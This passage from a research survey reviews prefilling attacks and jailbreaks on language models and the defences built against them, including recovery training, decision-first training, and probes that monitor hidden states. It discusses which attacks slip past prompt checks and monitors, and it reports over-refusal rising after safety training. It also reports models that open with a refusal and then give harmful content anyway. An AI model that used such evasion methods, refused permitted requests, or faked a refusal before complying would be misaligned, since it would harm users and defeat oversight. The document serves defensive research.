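A base model is a cleaner test because it has no safety training for the prefill to suppress. Kwon repeated the early cut on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% in the control. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. So the harmful answer depends on early attention to the prefill even without safety training. Safety training mostly affects what happens after the cut, when the aligned model sometimes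 refuses and the base model's text degrades.

Two other prefills in the same study support this reading. When the answer to a harmful request had to begin with "Here's a fun fact:" or "Sure, here is a poem about", the aligned model refused at most 7% of the time. The poem opening never produced harmful instructions, while the attack in that run produced them 47% of the time. An opening can therefore prevent a refusal without agreeing to anything harmful, and the rest of the answer depends on the kind of text the opening introduces.

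Safety training does have some effect. When the cut made compliant words less likely, the aligned model shifted the freed probability towards refusal words about eight times as strongly as the base model did (0.24 against 0.03 on Kwon's measure). This could be a suppressed mechanism becoming active again or just a learned fallback habit, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two. Ordinary continuation seems to be the larger part of the explanation, at least in models of this size. That balance may not hold in a much larger model with more safety training, and Claude Sonnet 4's slower decline is a reason for caution.

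### Training models to recover

If models never see an answer that turns back from harm, an obvious remedy is to show them some. Qi and colleagues built what they call safety recovery examples from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Training then raises

P(r | x, h_≤k)

which is the probability of the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half of the time k is 0, as in normal safety training, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. In a typical example, the answer begins with the first step for building a bomb and breaks off mid-step with "I cannot fulfill your request." The text is incoherent, and no human demonstrator would write it, which is why models lack practice with such cases.

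The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 of these examples. To preserve its normal behaviour, they mixed in harmless instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, paired with answers the model gave before fine-tuning. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
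| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The suffix and sampling attacks don't insert any text into the answer, so the retrained model's improvement against them supports the idea that they rely on the same weakness. Its general quality fell slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, it won 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining.

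All the prefills in the table are shorter than the 100 tokens that the training covered. When Zhang and colleagues gave 500-token prefills to a Gemma 2 9B model trained this way, it refused 58.1% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 0.4% for the model without this training. It refused between 47% and 61% of the requests in the three other collections. The training therefore still helped well beyond the length it covered, but the model continued about four in ten of the harmful AdvBench answers. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an arms race in which an attacker can always prefill more text than the defender trained for.

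Recovery training did little against AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the request by automatically searching for readable jailbreak prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 94% of the time on the recovery-trained Gemma and 92% on the original. The trained Gemma was no more cautious with harmless prompts, refusing 12.8% of those in XSTest, compared with 14.0% before training. A Llama 2 model trained the same way did refuse harmless prompts more often.

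Fine-tuning can quickly remove this protection, which is a more serious weakness for anyone who adapts models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on Alpaca's harmless instructions, and after only 50 training steps its refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens had dropped from 90% to 10%. They attribute the drop to a conflict between instruction data, which trains the model to continue smoothly from the answer so far, and recovery, which requires an abrupt break. Qi and colleagues also trained on Alpaca instructions without losing the effect, but they kept recovery examples in the training data, so developers may need to do the same every time they fine-tune.

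Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens the most. Six training steps on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. They therefore designed a training objective that keeps predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and lets later predictions change more freely. After full training on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with this constraint and 88.9% without it. Training on a harmless summarisation task raised the attack success rate to 3.2% with the constraint and 23.4% without it.

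This constraint protects the opening of the answer, so it is a good way to keep a shallow refusal intact during fine-tuning. But a model that has learned to recover at token 100 also needs its later predictions protected, and the objective is designed to constrain those only loosely. There is no obvious reason the constraint would prevent the loss that Zhang and colleagues measured.

Developers can also demonstrate recovery in the prompt, without any training. Xue and colleagues put example exchanges before the harmful request. In some, the answer starts to agree and then reverses with a word such as "however". On Vicuna 13B, these examples cut the success rate of six-token prefills on AdvBench from 90% to 5%, as measured by searching for refusal phrases. Examples with plain refusals left it at 91%, so the examples evidently had to show an answer changing course after it had started.

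The method worked less well on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, where the rate for the same model fell only from 78% to 62%. The examples also made most of the models refuse many harmless requests, and larger models were no better. Like recovery training, the method gives the model a pattern to copy, and the model may also copy it when the request is harmless.

### Answers that refuse and then comply

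Prefilling attacks replace the opening of an answer. A model can also open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content anyway. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found many such answers while studying models that write computer code.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on harmful cybersecurity examples and then gave it 110 harmful requests. For each request, they recorded the probability the model assigned to opening with a refusal and checked what followed in the full answer.

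| Probability of a refusing opening | Requests | Opened with refusal, then turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Of the 110 answers, 83 started as refusals and ended up harmful. A strong initial preference for refusal helped only a little, as 69% of answers in the group with the strongest preference still turned harmful. The groups are small. The model had also just been trained on harmful examples, so the figures don't describe an ordinary chat model.

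In the earlier experiment, planted refusals made almost all of the base models' answers safe, because text that starts with a refusal usually continues refusing. Fine-tuning on harmful examples can apparently overturn that pattern, so that a model apologizes and then gives the harmful answer anyway. This limits what the base-model experiment can prove. A test that searches only the first words for refusal phrases would score these answers as safe, and a monitor that stops checking after an apology would miss the harmful content that follows.

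The fine-tuning left information about harm inside the models. Tian and colleagues trained new probes on the last prompt token of three fine-tuned models, and the probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97 in the late layers. The same models complied with about 97% to 98% of harmful coding requests. But a new probe can find any such information that remains, so this result doesn't show that the original refusal mechanism survived.

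SafeHold is a remedy for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The company adds eight trusted safety requests of its own to the training. It uses them to keep the model's predictions for the first answer token close to the original model's across the whole vocabulary. It also trains the model on every word of complete refusals, so that an answer that opens with a refusal continues as one.

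SafeHold reduced the average attack success rate by 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning, and the models refused only 2.7% of harmless XSTest prompts on average. Using both goals together worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, which suggests that protecting the opening isn't enough after harmful fine-tuning. But the refusals in this training start at the beginning of an answer, while recovery examples teach the different skill of turning back from a harmful opening. SafeHold also works only if the company controls the training, so it can't protect an open-weight model that someone fine-tunes at home.

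### Deciding before answering

Recovery training is meant to make refusal work later in the answer. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a safety decision in the opening, because the opening determines most of what follows. The model starts every turn by writing a short assessment of what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply.

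The decision is a visible word, so a simple rule can check it during training, without a second model to judge the reply. Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning on conversations they had built from requests known to be harmful or harmless. In one version, the model gets a reward of 1 if its decision in the final turn matches the conversation's known type and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. Judging the decision instead of the reply's content works because the reply tends to match the decision. When the researchers forced the decision to be "refuse", every reply was safe, even before training.

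The method targets multi-turn attacks, in which a user spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. The table gives results for the version with the rule-based reward. The safety figure is an average over five collections of such conversations.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen3 8B, original | Qwen3 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to multi-turn attacks | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
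| Over-refusal on XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Over-refusal on XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

Asking for an assessment in the system prompt, without the training, raised Llama's safety figure only to 66.3%, so most of the improvement came from the training. But the training also increased over-refusal considerably. It doubled or more than tripled on XSTest, and on XSB, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, both trained models refused more than half. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, and general test scores stayed almost unchanged, but users whose harmless questions sound dangerous would notice more refusals.

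Like a prompt check, this design decides whether to comply before the reply begins, though it does so in words, and nothing in the method corrects a wrong "comply" during the reply. The safety tests in the table also assume that the attacker writes only the user's messages. An attacker who can prefill the answer could also write the assessment and the decision, which would help the attack because replies tend to follow the decision.

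## Whether a prompt check can see a prefilling attack

A prompt check can detect a harmful request despite a prefilled answer if its probe runs on the last prompt token. The prefilled words come after that token, so they don't change the probe's score. If the probe runs on the last token of the whole input instead, its score also depends on the prefilled words, which the attacker chooses.

### Which token the probe reads

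Suppose a harmful prompt is 40 tokens long, including the assistant header, and an attacker plants "Sure, here is" after it, which adds four tokens. At any given layer,

h₄₀ = F(x₁, …, x₄₀)

h₄₄ = F(x₁, …, x₄₄)

where x_i is token i and F stands for everything the model computes up to that layer. The planted tokens are x₄₁ to x₄₄. They don't appear in the first line, so the attacker can't use them to change h₄₀, but they can change h₄₄ a great deal.

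The two positions are easy to mix up in software. If the software joins the prefill to the prompt and processes both in one pass, code that reads "the last token of the input" picks token 40 in ordinary use and token 44 during an attack. A developer who tests only plain requests would never notice. A prefill can also affect a probe that averages over all input tokens. The four prefilled tokens in this example make up 9% of the average, and a 400-token prefill would make up 91%.

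Kwon measured how much the planted words matter on Qwen2.5-1.5B by projecting the hidden state at the start of the answer onto the harm probe's direction, where a higher value means more harmful. Harmful requests scored 2.80 without a prefill and 0.22 with "Sure, here is". The score fell further, to −0.11 with "Sure, here is a poem about" and −0.82 with "Here's a fun fact:", although the requests were just as harmful.

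The value at that position therefore reflects the planted text, and Kwon doesn't treat the drop as a measurement of the refusal decision. The drop is still a problem for a defence that relies on that value, because a threshold of 1.5 would catch the typical plain request but miss the same request when any of these three openings is prefilled.

### What the last prompt token reveals

At the last prompt token, by contrast, the probe still gave the harmful requests high scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B and three other small models, even though the prefill nearly eliminated refusals.

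| Model | Refusal, plain harmful requests | Refusal with the prefill | Probe score, harmful requests answered | Probe score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

The prefill can't change these scores, so the experiment shows only that they were high to begin with. A prompt probe therefore detects the request but not tampering with the answer. It would flag the same request without a prefill, when the model would probably have refused anyway.

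Kwon also checked whether the probe was just detecting alarming words. AdvBench requests with trigger words averaged 0.983, and those without them averaged 0.982, so the probe doesn't depend on such words.

The probe's score depends on the style of the request, and training on a mixture of harmful sources didn't fix that. The extra data raised the average score on XSTest by 0.40 for both unsafe prompts (from 0.49 to 0.89) and harmless ones (from 0.21 to 0.61), while the AUC barely changed (0.79 before, 0.78 after). The probe flagged more prompts without getting better at telling the two groups apart, which explains why false alarms rose from 12% to 64%.

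The probe flagged every attacked request and none of the ordinary harmless instructions, but this is the same easy comparison as before, and the prefill does not affect it. Kwon points out that commercial classifiers that screen the user's message resist prefilling for the same reason.

### A blind-spot argument and its withdrawn results

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) argues that prompt gates such as CAST and AlphaSteer cannot detect prefilling attacks, but Mitra has withdrawn the paper's experimental results. In a note on version 2, dated November 2026, Mitra reports that errors in the evaluation code leave the original results unsupported. The withdrawal covers both the finding that these defences miss prefilling attacks and the performance of Mitra's proposed alternative, a probe that reads the first few answer tokens and halts the answer.

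The note links to a list of known issues in the paper's code repository. According to the note, the theoretical argument is unaffected. The body of version 2 still contains the old figures and conclusions, so a reader who skips the note could easily cite them as current. Anyone who wants to rely on the paper's claims needs new experiments, although the withdrawal doesn't show that the claims are false.

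The theoretical argument concerns gates that compare a hidden state with a benign reference, such as a region or subspace built from harmless prompts. Call that reference B, and let g(h) be the gate's output. The gate stays shut for anything inside the reference:

g(h) = 0 whenever h is in B

If an attack produces a hidden state inside B, the gate doesn't open and the defence does nothing. Mitra concludes that gates of this kind can't detect such attacks, whether the check runs once on the prompt or at every token.

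This is true, but it comes close to restating the premise. Any detector that doesn't always trigger will miss the attacks that don't trigger it. This includes Mitra's own response probe, which misses any attack that keeps its score below the threshold. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a probe on the answer over a gate on the prompt.

The argument needs evidence that prefilling puts the hidden state inside the benign reference, but it includes none. Mitra's explanation is that compliant text in the assistant's turn makes the hidden state at the prompt's final token resemble harmless compliance. This is impossible if that token is the last one before the answer, because the prefilled text comes after it. The explanation can work only if the "prompt" includes the prefill, so that the gate reads something like token 44 in the earlier example. Kwon's low projections make a shift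 towards the harmless side plausible at that position. But they measure one direction in one model, and a state can score low along that direction and still lie outside the reference.

In the made-up AlphaSteer example, harmless prompts lay along the first axis and a harmful prompt sat at (4, 2). An attack that moved the state to (4, 0) would get no correction. A prefill can't change the state at the last prompt token, which stays at (4, 2). At the last planted token, the state could be (4, 0), but it could also be (4, 2) or (1, 3), and there is no reason in the argument to think (4, 0) is more likely.

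The claim about checking at every token depends on a much stronger premise. An attack needs only one hidden state inside B to get past a prompt check, but to get past a check on each of 200 answer tokens, it needs all 200 hidden states inside B, including those where the model is writing out harmful steps. Mitra's argument assumes this is possible without establishing whether real attacks can do it, so it doesn't show that repeated checks are useless.

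Mitra also describes two mechanisms behind the supposed blind spot. In one, the hidden state falls inside the benign region and the gate stays shut, as the blind-spot argument requires. In the other, the prefill shifts the hidden states away from the data used to fit the defence, which still applies a correction but aims it badly. The blind-spot argument can't explain this second case, because the gate opens. The paper assigned these mechanisms to particular models based on experiments that Mitra has now withdrawn.

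### Three ways a prompt check can fail

A badly aimed correction and a silent gate both end in a harmful answer, and an attack success rate counts them together. For deciding when to read, it helps to keep three failures apart:

- The probe misses a harmful request that is present in the prompt.
- The probe fires, but the steering doesn't produce a refusal.
- The prompt gives no sign of harm until the answer unfolds.

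Checking again during generation could help when the prompt check misses a harmful request or when harm appears late in the answer. It does little when the steering itself fails, because the defence has already detected the harm.

### The probe misses the request

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) studied harmful requests that probes missed in three open-weight models. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a defence in which a separate component trained to refuse runs only if a probe on the last prompt token triggers it. Doda trained the probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on harmful requests from SorryBench, both as written and wrapped in jailbreak templates that add role play or other misleading instructions.

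| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, last-token probe | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreak templates, last-token probe | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| XSTest's harmless prompts, last-token probe | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Requests in jailbreak templates, sequence model | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| XSTest's harmless prompts, sequence model | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

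The first two rows use the same requests, so the wrapping accounts for the difference. Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but the probes already flag roughly a quarter to a third of XSTest's harmless prompts.

Doda looked for the cause in the probe's first step, which reduces each hidden state to 64 numbers by multiplying it by a matrix W. Whatever W discards can't affect the score. For a direction d, the share that survives is

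E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

where Π projects onto the part of the space that W keeps. For the direction from harmless to plainly harmful training prompts, E was between 9% and 13%. For the direction from harmless prompts to the missed jailbreaks, it was only 2.4% to 3.5%. A random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would average 64/4,096, or 1.6%, so the probe captures little more of the missed jailbreaks than it would by chance. Keeping more numbers didn't reliably help. With 1,024 instead of 64, detection of wrapped requests rose from 72% to 78% on Llama but fell from 64% to 56% on OLMo.

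The information may still be available earlier in the prompt. In 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks, Doda could locate the original request inside the wrapped text, and the same probe fired there every time. But the probe fires somewhere in almost any prompt, so this is limited evidence. When Doda used the highest score across all prompt tokens, the probe flagged every jailbreak and also every harmless XSTest prompt. On Llama, the scores for those harmless prompts averaged 0.998 at the highest-scoring token and 0.229 at the last token.

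The sequence model in the table is better evidence. It looks at how the hidden states change from token to token across the user's message, after reducing each one to 64 principal components. Doda fitted one hidden Markov model to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones. (A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values.) For a sequence z of T tokens, the score is

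s(z) = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(z) − log p_harmless(z)]

A high score means the harmful model fits the sequence better. Doda trained the detector and set its threshold on plain prompts only, yet it caught 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the last-token probes missed, with fewer false alarms. Doda offers it as a diagnostic tool and hasn't tested it against attackers who know about it.

All of this happens before the model writes anything. So if a check misses a request, that is a reason to read more hidden states, but some of those can come from the prompt. For example, a sequence model that reads the hidden states across the user's message is still a prompt check.

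Some rewrites are harder to detect because they change how the model represents the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tests a detector called Latent Guard, which uses the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction, before the template tokens. It classifies an instruction as harmful if that hidden state is closer to the average for harmful instructions than to the average for harmless ones, taking all layers together. The table shows its accuracy on prompts that had jailbroken each model.

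| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 41.6% | 65% | 75% |

Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier model from Meta, did worse on the persuasive rewrites, catching between 0% and 18% of them. For some persuasive prompts, the hidden state at the end of the instruction was closer to the harmless average. A probe that reads the answer is more likely to catch these prompts if the model writes something recognisably harmful.

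### The probe fires but steering fails

The small models in Kwon's test did not need a better probe. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, taken from different tokens. This separation may partly explain why the models complied.

The researchers looked at harmful instructions that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, both at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the answer. At the end of the instruction, the accepted harmful instructions resembled other harmful instructions, and the refused harmless ones resembled other harmless ones. At the last template token, the accepted harmful instructions resembled accepted harmless ones, and the refused harmless ones resembled refused harmful ones. The grouping seems to depend mainly on harmfulness at the end of the instruction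 and on refusal a few tokens later.

The template tokens also affect behaviour. Removing the ones after the instruction lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on AdvBench from 96% to 59%, and the other two models' rates by about 15 and 17 points.

To get causal evidence, the researchers reversed the usual replies by asking after each instruction whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a harmless instruction, Qwen2 normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction pushed it towards "Certainly", as if the instruction had become harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". So a refusal vector can make a model more likely to produce refusing words without changing how it judges the request, and a probe can detect harm even when the model isn't close to refusing.

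An earlier version of Kwon's analysis shows why the causal test matters. Kwon found a low cosine similarity, about 0.1, between a harm direction and a refusal direction on XSTest, and concluded that refusal depends on a separate feature. Kwon later retracted that conclusion. Many of the refusals in that dataset were responses to harmless prompts with alarming words, so the refusal direction partly captured vocabulary. In a better-controlled comparison, refusal depended mainly on harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports a cosine of about 0.1 on Llama 2, which would be open to the same objection if it were the only evidence, but the reversed-reply task doesn't rely on that number.

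The two papers are in tension because Kwon's probe reads the last template token, where refusal is supposed to dominate. If the probe were detecting an upcoming refusal, a high score would be weak evidence of harm. But Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of XSTest's harmless prompts in Kwon's comparison, and those prompts averaged only 0.225 on the probe. SmolLM2 refused only 63% of plain harmful requests, and those requests still averaged very high on its probe. The probe therefore seems to detect harm at that position too. The papers tested different models, and a trained probe can use a weak signal that a comparison of averages would miss.

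A trigger trained to detect refusal would be riskier. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) applies a refusal probe to reasoning models. In some of them, the refusal score stayed high during the thinking, then dropped sharply over the last few template tokens before the answer. Phi and Qwen3's thinking model showed little or no drop. On an affected model, a defence that read the refusal score at the last token could fail to trigger just as the model shifted towards complying.

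A defence can detect that a request is harmful and still fail to make the model refuse it. Kwon added the harm direction to every prefilled run, at various layers and strengths. The best setting raised refusal of harmful requests to 83%, but the model also refused 40% of harmless ones. A defence that steered only when the prompt probe fired would leave most harmless requests unsteered, so it would refuse fewer than 40% of them. Even so, the model did not refuse 17% of the harmful requests at the best setting.

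Kwon also tried steering along a direction built from the model's own decisions. With a weaker prefill, "I understand you're asking", Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. The harm score predicted which ones it refused moderately well, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer, so the harm signal still had some influence when the prefill was mild. A full linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 0.85. But adding the average difference between refused and answered requests restored no refusals under the stronger prefill, at any steering strength. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the decision is spread over several directions and that steering along one of them isn't enough.

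A second reading at token 20 would probably just confirm the prompt probe's alarm. The defence needs a better response to that alarm, such as steering with a different vector or steering a different set of tokens. It could also return a fixed refusal instead of steering as soon as the prompt probe fires. That would defeat the prefill, since the model would never continue from it, but every false alarm would block a harmless request outright.

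### The prompt gives no sign of harm

Sometimes a better probe on the prompt would not help either, because the same prompt can lead to different answers when the model samples its words. Suppose that 5 out of 100 answers to an ambiguous prompt turn harmful. Separating them from the other 95 requires checking the answers, because a prompt check gives all 100 the same score and so either steers the harmless answers too or leaves the harmful ones alone.

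Cunningham and colleagues found that requests split into innocent-looking fragments were easier to detect once the model had begun to respond. These requests are an intermediate case between a harmful request that the prompt check misses and a prompt with no sign of harm. The information is in the prompt, and a good enough reader could put it together. But if the model only does so while writing its response, a probe on the last prompt token can detect little.

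Prefilling can also put harmful content in the answer, which a prompt check doesn't cover. A prompt probe's resistance to Kwon's attacks relies on the harmful request always being in the user's message. An attacker who controls the start of the answer could instead send a harmless message, such as "Please continue", and put the topic and first step of a dangerous procedure in the answer. The probe would correctly give this message a low score, because the message itself is harmless. To catch this attack, a defence has to check the prefilled text or what the model writes after it.

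## Which hidden states reveal harm during an answer

A check during decoding can read far more hidden states than a check on the prompt, but this doesn't necessarily make harm easier to detect. Each token's hidden state partly encodes its own token and the word likely to come next, and most words in a harmful answer, such as "the" or "then", are harmless on their own.

Four defences deal with this in different ways. *Root Defense Strategies* (RDS; Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reads the newest token of the answer. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages over recent tokens. Any-Depth Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) reinserts the assistant header partway through the answer and reads the hidden state there. SafeProbing, introduced in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), inserts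 the start of a warning and measures how readily the model would complete it.

| Defence | What it reads | What the classifier learns from | Attacks in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS | The newest answer token, at the top layer | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests | Plain harmful requests |
| TrajGuard | A running average over recent tokens in eight layers | 10,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless instructions | 12 jailbreaks in the user's message |
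| Any-Depth Alignment | A re-inserted assistant header | 600,000 readings from partial answers | Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, and four jailbreaks |
| SafeProbing | The probability of a warning phrase | Nothing, or about 1,000 examples in the fine-tuned version | Seven jailbreaks in the user's message |

Of the four, only Any-Depth Alignment was built and tested for answers that someone else has begun. The results for the others may not carry over to prefilling. (Mitra's probe on the first few answer tokens has no valid results to compare with these.)

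### The newest token

Zeng and colleagues trained their classifier on requests and then applied it to answers. The classifier is a linear probe that uses only a few principal components of each hidden state, and a higher score means more harmful. On plain requests from other datasets, its AUC was 0.99 or 1.00 in all five models, but on XSTest it was between 0.65 and 0.89.

The researchers then let each model answer the 200 training requests and plotted the hidden states of the first eight answer tokens. Answers to harmless requests stayed on the harmless side of the boundary, and so did answers that complied with harmful requests. Some refusals landed on the harmful side. A threshold on a single token would therefore flag some refusals and miss the harmful answers.

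A possible explanation is that the classifier learned to predict refusal instead of harm. In its training data, the two labels were almost the same, because the five models each complied with 0 to 9 of the 100 harmful requests and refused 0 to 3 of the harmless ones. A classifier that predicts refusal would give refusing words a high score wherever they appear. Using the top layer makes this explanation more likely, because the model picks its next word directly from that layer's output. The explanation also fits how the defence uses the score. According to the equations, it picks the candidate token with the highest score, although the text describes that token as the least harmful.

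The plots also contain very few harmful answers. Llama 3 8B produced nine and Vicuna 7B produced five. The other three models produced none, so they had no harmful tokens to examine.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that one step can't separate harmful tokens from harmless ones but that several steps can. Their plots support the first claim. For the second, they point out that a model sampling its words at random sometimes refuses and then answers anyway, so one reading can't establish that the rest of the text is safe. This would be true however good the classifier was, so it is a reason to keep checking but doesn't show that combining several weak readings gives a reliable one. The paper gives no accuracy for a classifier that combines them. RDS as a whole does reduce compliance with harmful requests, but it works by re-ranking candidate words, and a score that favours refusing words could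 reduce compliance without detecting harm.

### A running average

TrajGuard uses two reference groups of hidden states, one from harmless instructions and one from harmful ones. Liu and colleagues reduced each hidden state to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, then recorded the mean and spread of each group. During the answer, TrajGuard measures how far the current hidden state is from each group.

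Ordinary distance would be misleading here, because hidden states vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d(h) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where z is the reduced hidden state, μ is the group's mean and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. If the numbers vary independently, the formula just divides each difference by the usual spread in that direction before combining them.

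Suppose, for example, that z has two numbers and the harmless group is centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 4 in the first number and 1 in the second. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are the same straight-line distance from the centre. But (4, 0) is only one standard deviation away, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1 and it looks like an ordinary harmless state, while (0, 4) is four standard deviations away and has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.

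TrajGuard subtracts one distance from the other:

r = d_harmless(h) − d_harmful(h)

If the harmful group in the example has the same spread and is centred on (0, 5), the point (0, 4) is at distance 1 from it, so r = 4 − 1 = 3. The point (4, 0) is at distance about 5.1 from the harmful group, so r ≈ 1 − 5.1 = −4.1. A rising r means the answer is moving away from the harmless group and towards the harmful one.

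A single token's r is noisy, so the method smooths it several times. It averages each hidden state with the two before it, takes a trimmed average of r over the last eight tokens (which drops extreme values), and averages the result over eight layers. The final score carries over most of its previous value:

p_t = 0.8 p_{t−1} + 0.2 r̄_t

where r̄_t is the smoothed value at token t. If r̄ jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the score reaches 0.2 after one token, 0.67 after five and 0.89 after ten. One odd word barely moves it. When the score stays above a threshold, TrajGuard pauses the answer and asks the target model itself to read the text and decide whether it is safe.

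The reference groups contain only instructions, because models often refuse harmful requests instead of producing harmful answers to learn from. The method uses jailbreaks to choose its eight layers, but those jailbreaks share no prompts or templates with the test set.

At the end of the prompt, the jailbreaks often scored about the same as harmless text. As the answers went on, the jailbreaks' average score moved towards the harmful group, while the scores of harmless answers stayed the same. The timing varied a lot between models. Vicuna 7B crossed the threshold almost immediately, while Llama 2 7B took more than 37 tokens.

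Liu and colleagues report an average defence rate of 95% over 12 attacks and four models. The defence rate is one minus the attack success rate after both stages, so it measures the whole system and includes attacks that would have failed anyway. TrajGuard lowered the attack success rate from about 65% to about 5%.

These figures still provide some evidence about the hidden-state score, because the text is judged only after the score raises an alarm. The models always chose their most likely word, so an answer that raised no alarm would have been the same without the defence. The score must therefore have raised an alarm in at least nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. However, without the second stage, the false alarm rate was 18.4%. So the score is sensitive, but there is weaker evidence that it distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones on the same subjects.

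When an attack puts the request in code, the prompt contains no plainly harmful words. Liu and colleagues argue that the model has to decode the request internally to answer it, which exposes the harm. Their main results only partly support this, as the success rate of these attacks fell from about 29% to 14%. But many of the misses came from the second-stage judge. When the researchers replaced it with a safety model trained on similar attacks, the average success rate fell to about 7%, which means the hidden-state score had flagged attacks that the original judge dismissed.

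The method also worked on Qwen3 32B, the largest model in the study, with a reported average attack success of 0.05. The text gives this as 0.05%, but the paper's other tables give the same measure as a fraction, so the intended figure is probably 5%.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the score may be responding to plainly stated harmful topics. The prompt describes a science fiction story, asks for euphemisms, and tells the model to begin with a sentence offering a tutorial on manipulating people. Llama 2 starts to write that sentence, and the alarm comes after about 16 tokens. At that point the answer contains no advice on manipulation. It has only repeated the harmful topic in plain words, without the story around it. Detecting this is useful, and it is roughly what a classifier fitted to plain instructions should be good at, but it isn't the same as recognising harmful instructions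 as the model writes them.

### A re-inserted header

Any-Depth Alignment reads the hidden state of one assistant-header token at one layer, rather than the hidden states of ordinary answer tokens. At the chosen depth in the answer, it branches from the cache and adds the assistant header to the branch, as if a new answer were about to start. In Llama 3.1 8B the probe reads the word "assistant" at layer 15, and in Gemma 2 9B it reads "model" at layer 23. The method then discards the branch, so the main answer never contains the extra tokens.

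Reading the hidden state at the header token removes one source of noise. The newest answer token might be "acid", "the" or a comma, and each affects the hidden state differently. Because the header token is always the same, any difference between two readings must come from the text before it.

To train the probe, Zhang and colleagues collected 22,000 harmless answers from WildChat and WildJailbreak, two public collections of conversations, and 11,000 harmful ones. According to the appendix, the harmful answers came from a jailbroken GPT model, although the main text suggests that they came from the public collections too. They cut each answer at 500 tokens and inserted the header every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 readings for training and 60,000 for validation. A plain logistic regression on these readings reached a validation accuracy above 99.5% in every model family they tested, compared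 with about 67% for always guessing "harmless".

Probes trained the same way on the newest answer token did worse at every layer. The fixed token explains some of the advantage, but apparently not all. A newline is also the same every time, but on Llama 3.1 8B a probe reading an inserted newline did clearly worse than one reading any header token. The word for the assistant's role often worked best, even better than the header's last token.

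Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that safety training teaches the model to assess the conversation at the header, because refusals normally begin there. They looked for this in Gemma 2 with a tool that breaks hidden states into more interpretable features. On one harmful answer, the features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout the text and became active on the inserted header. This is a single example, and the tool was made for the base version of the model, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

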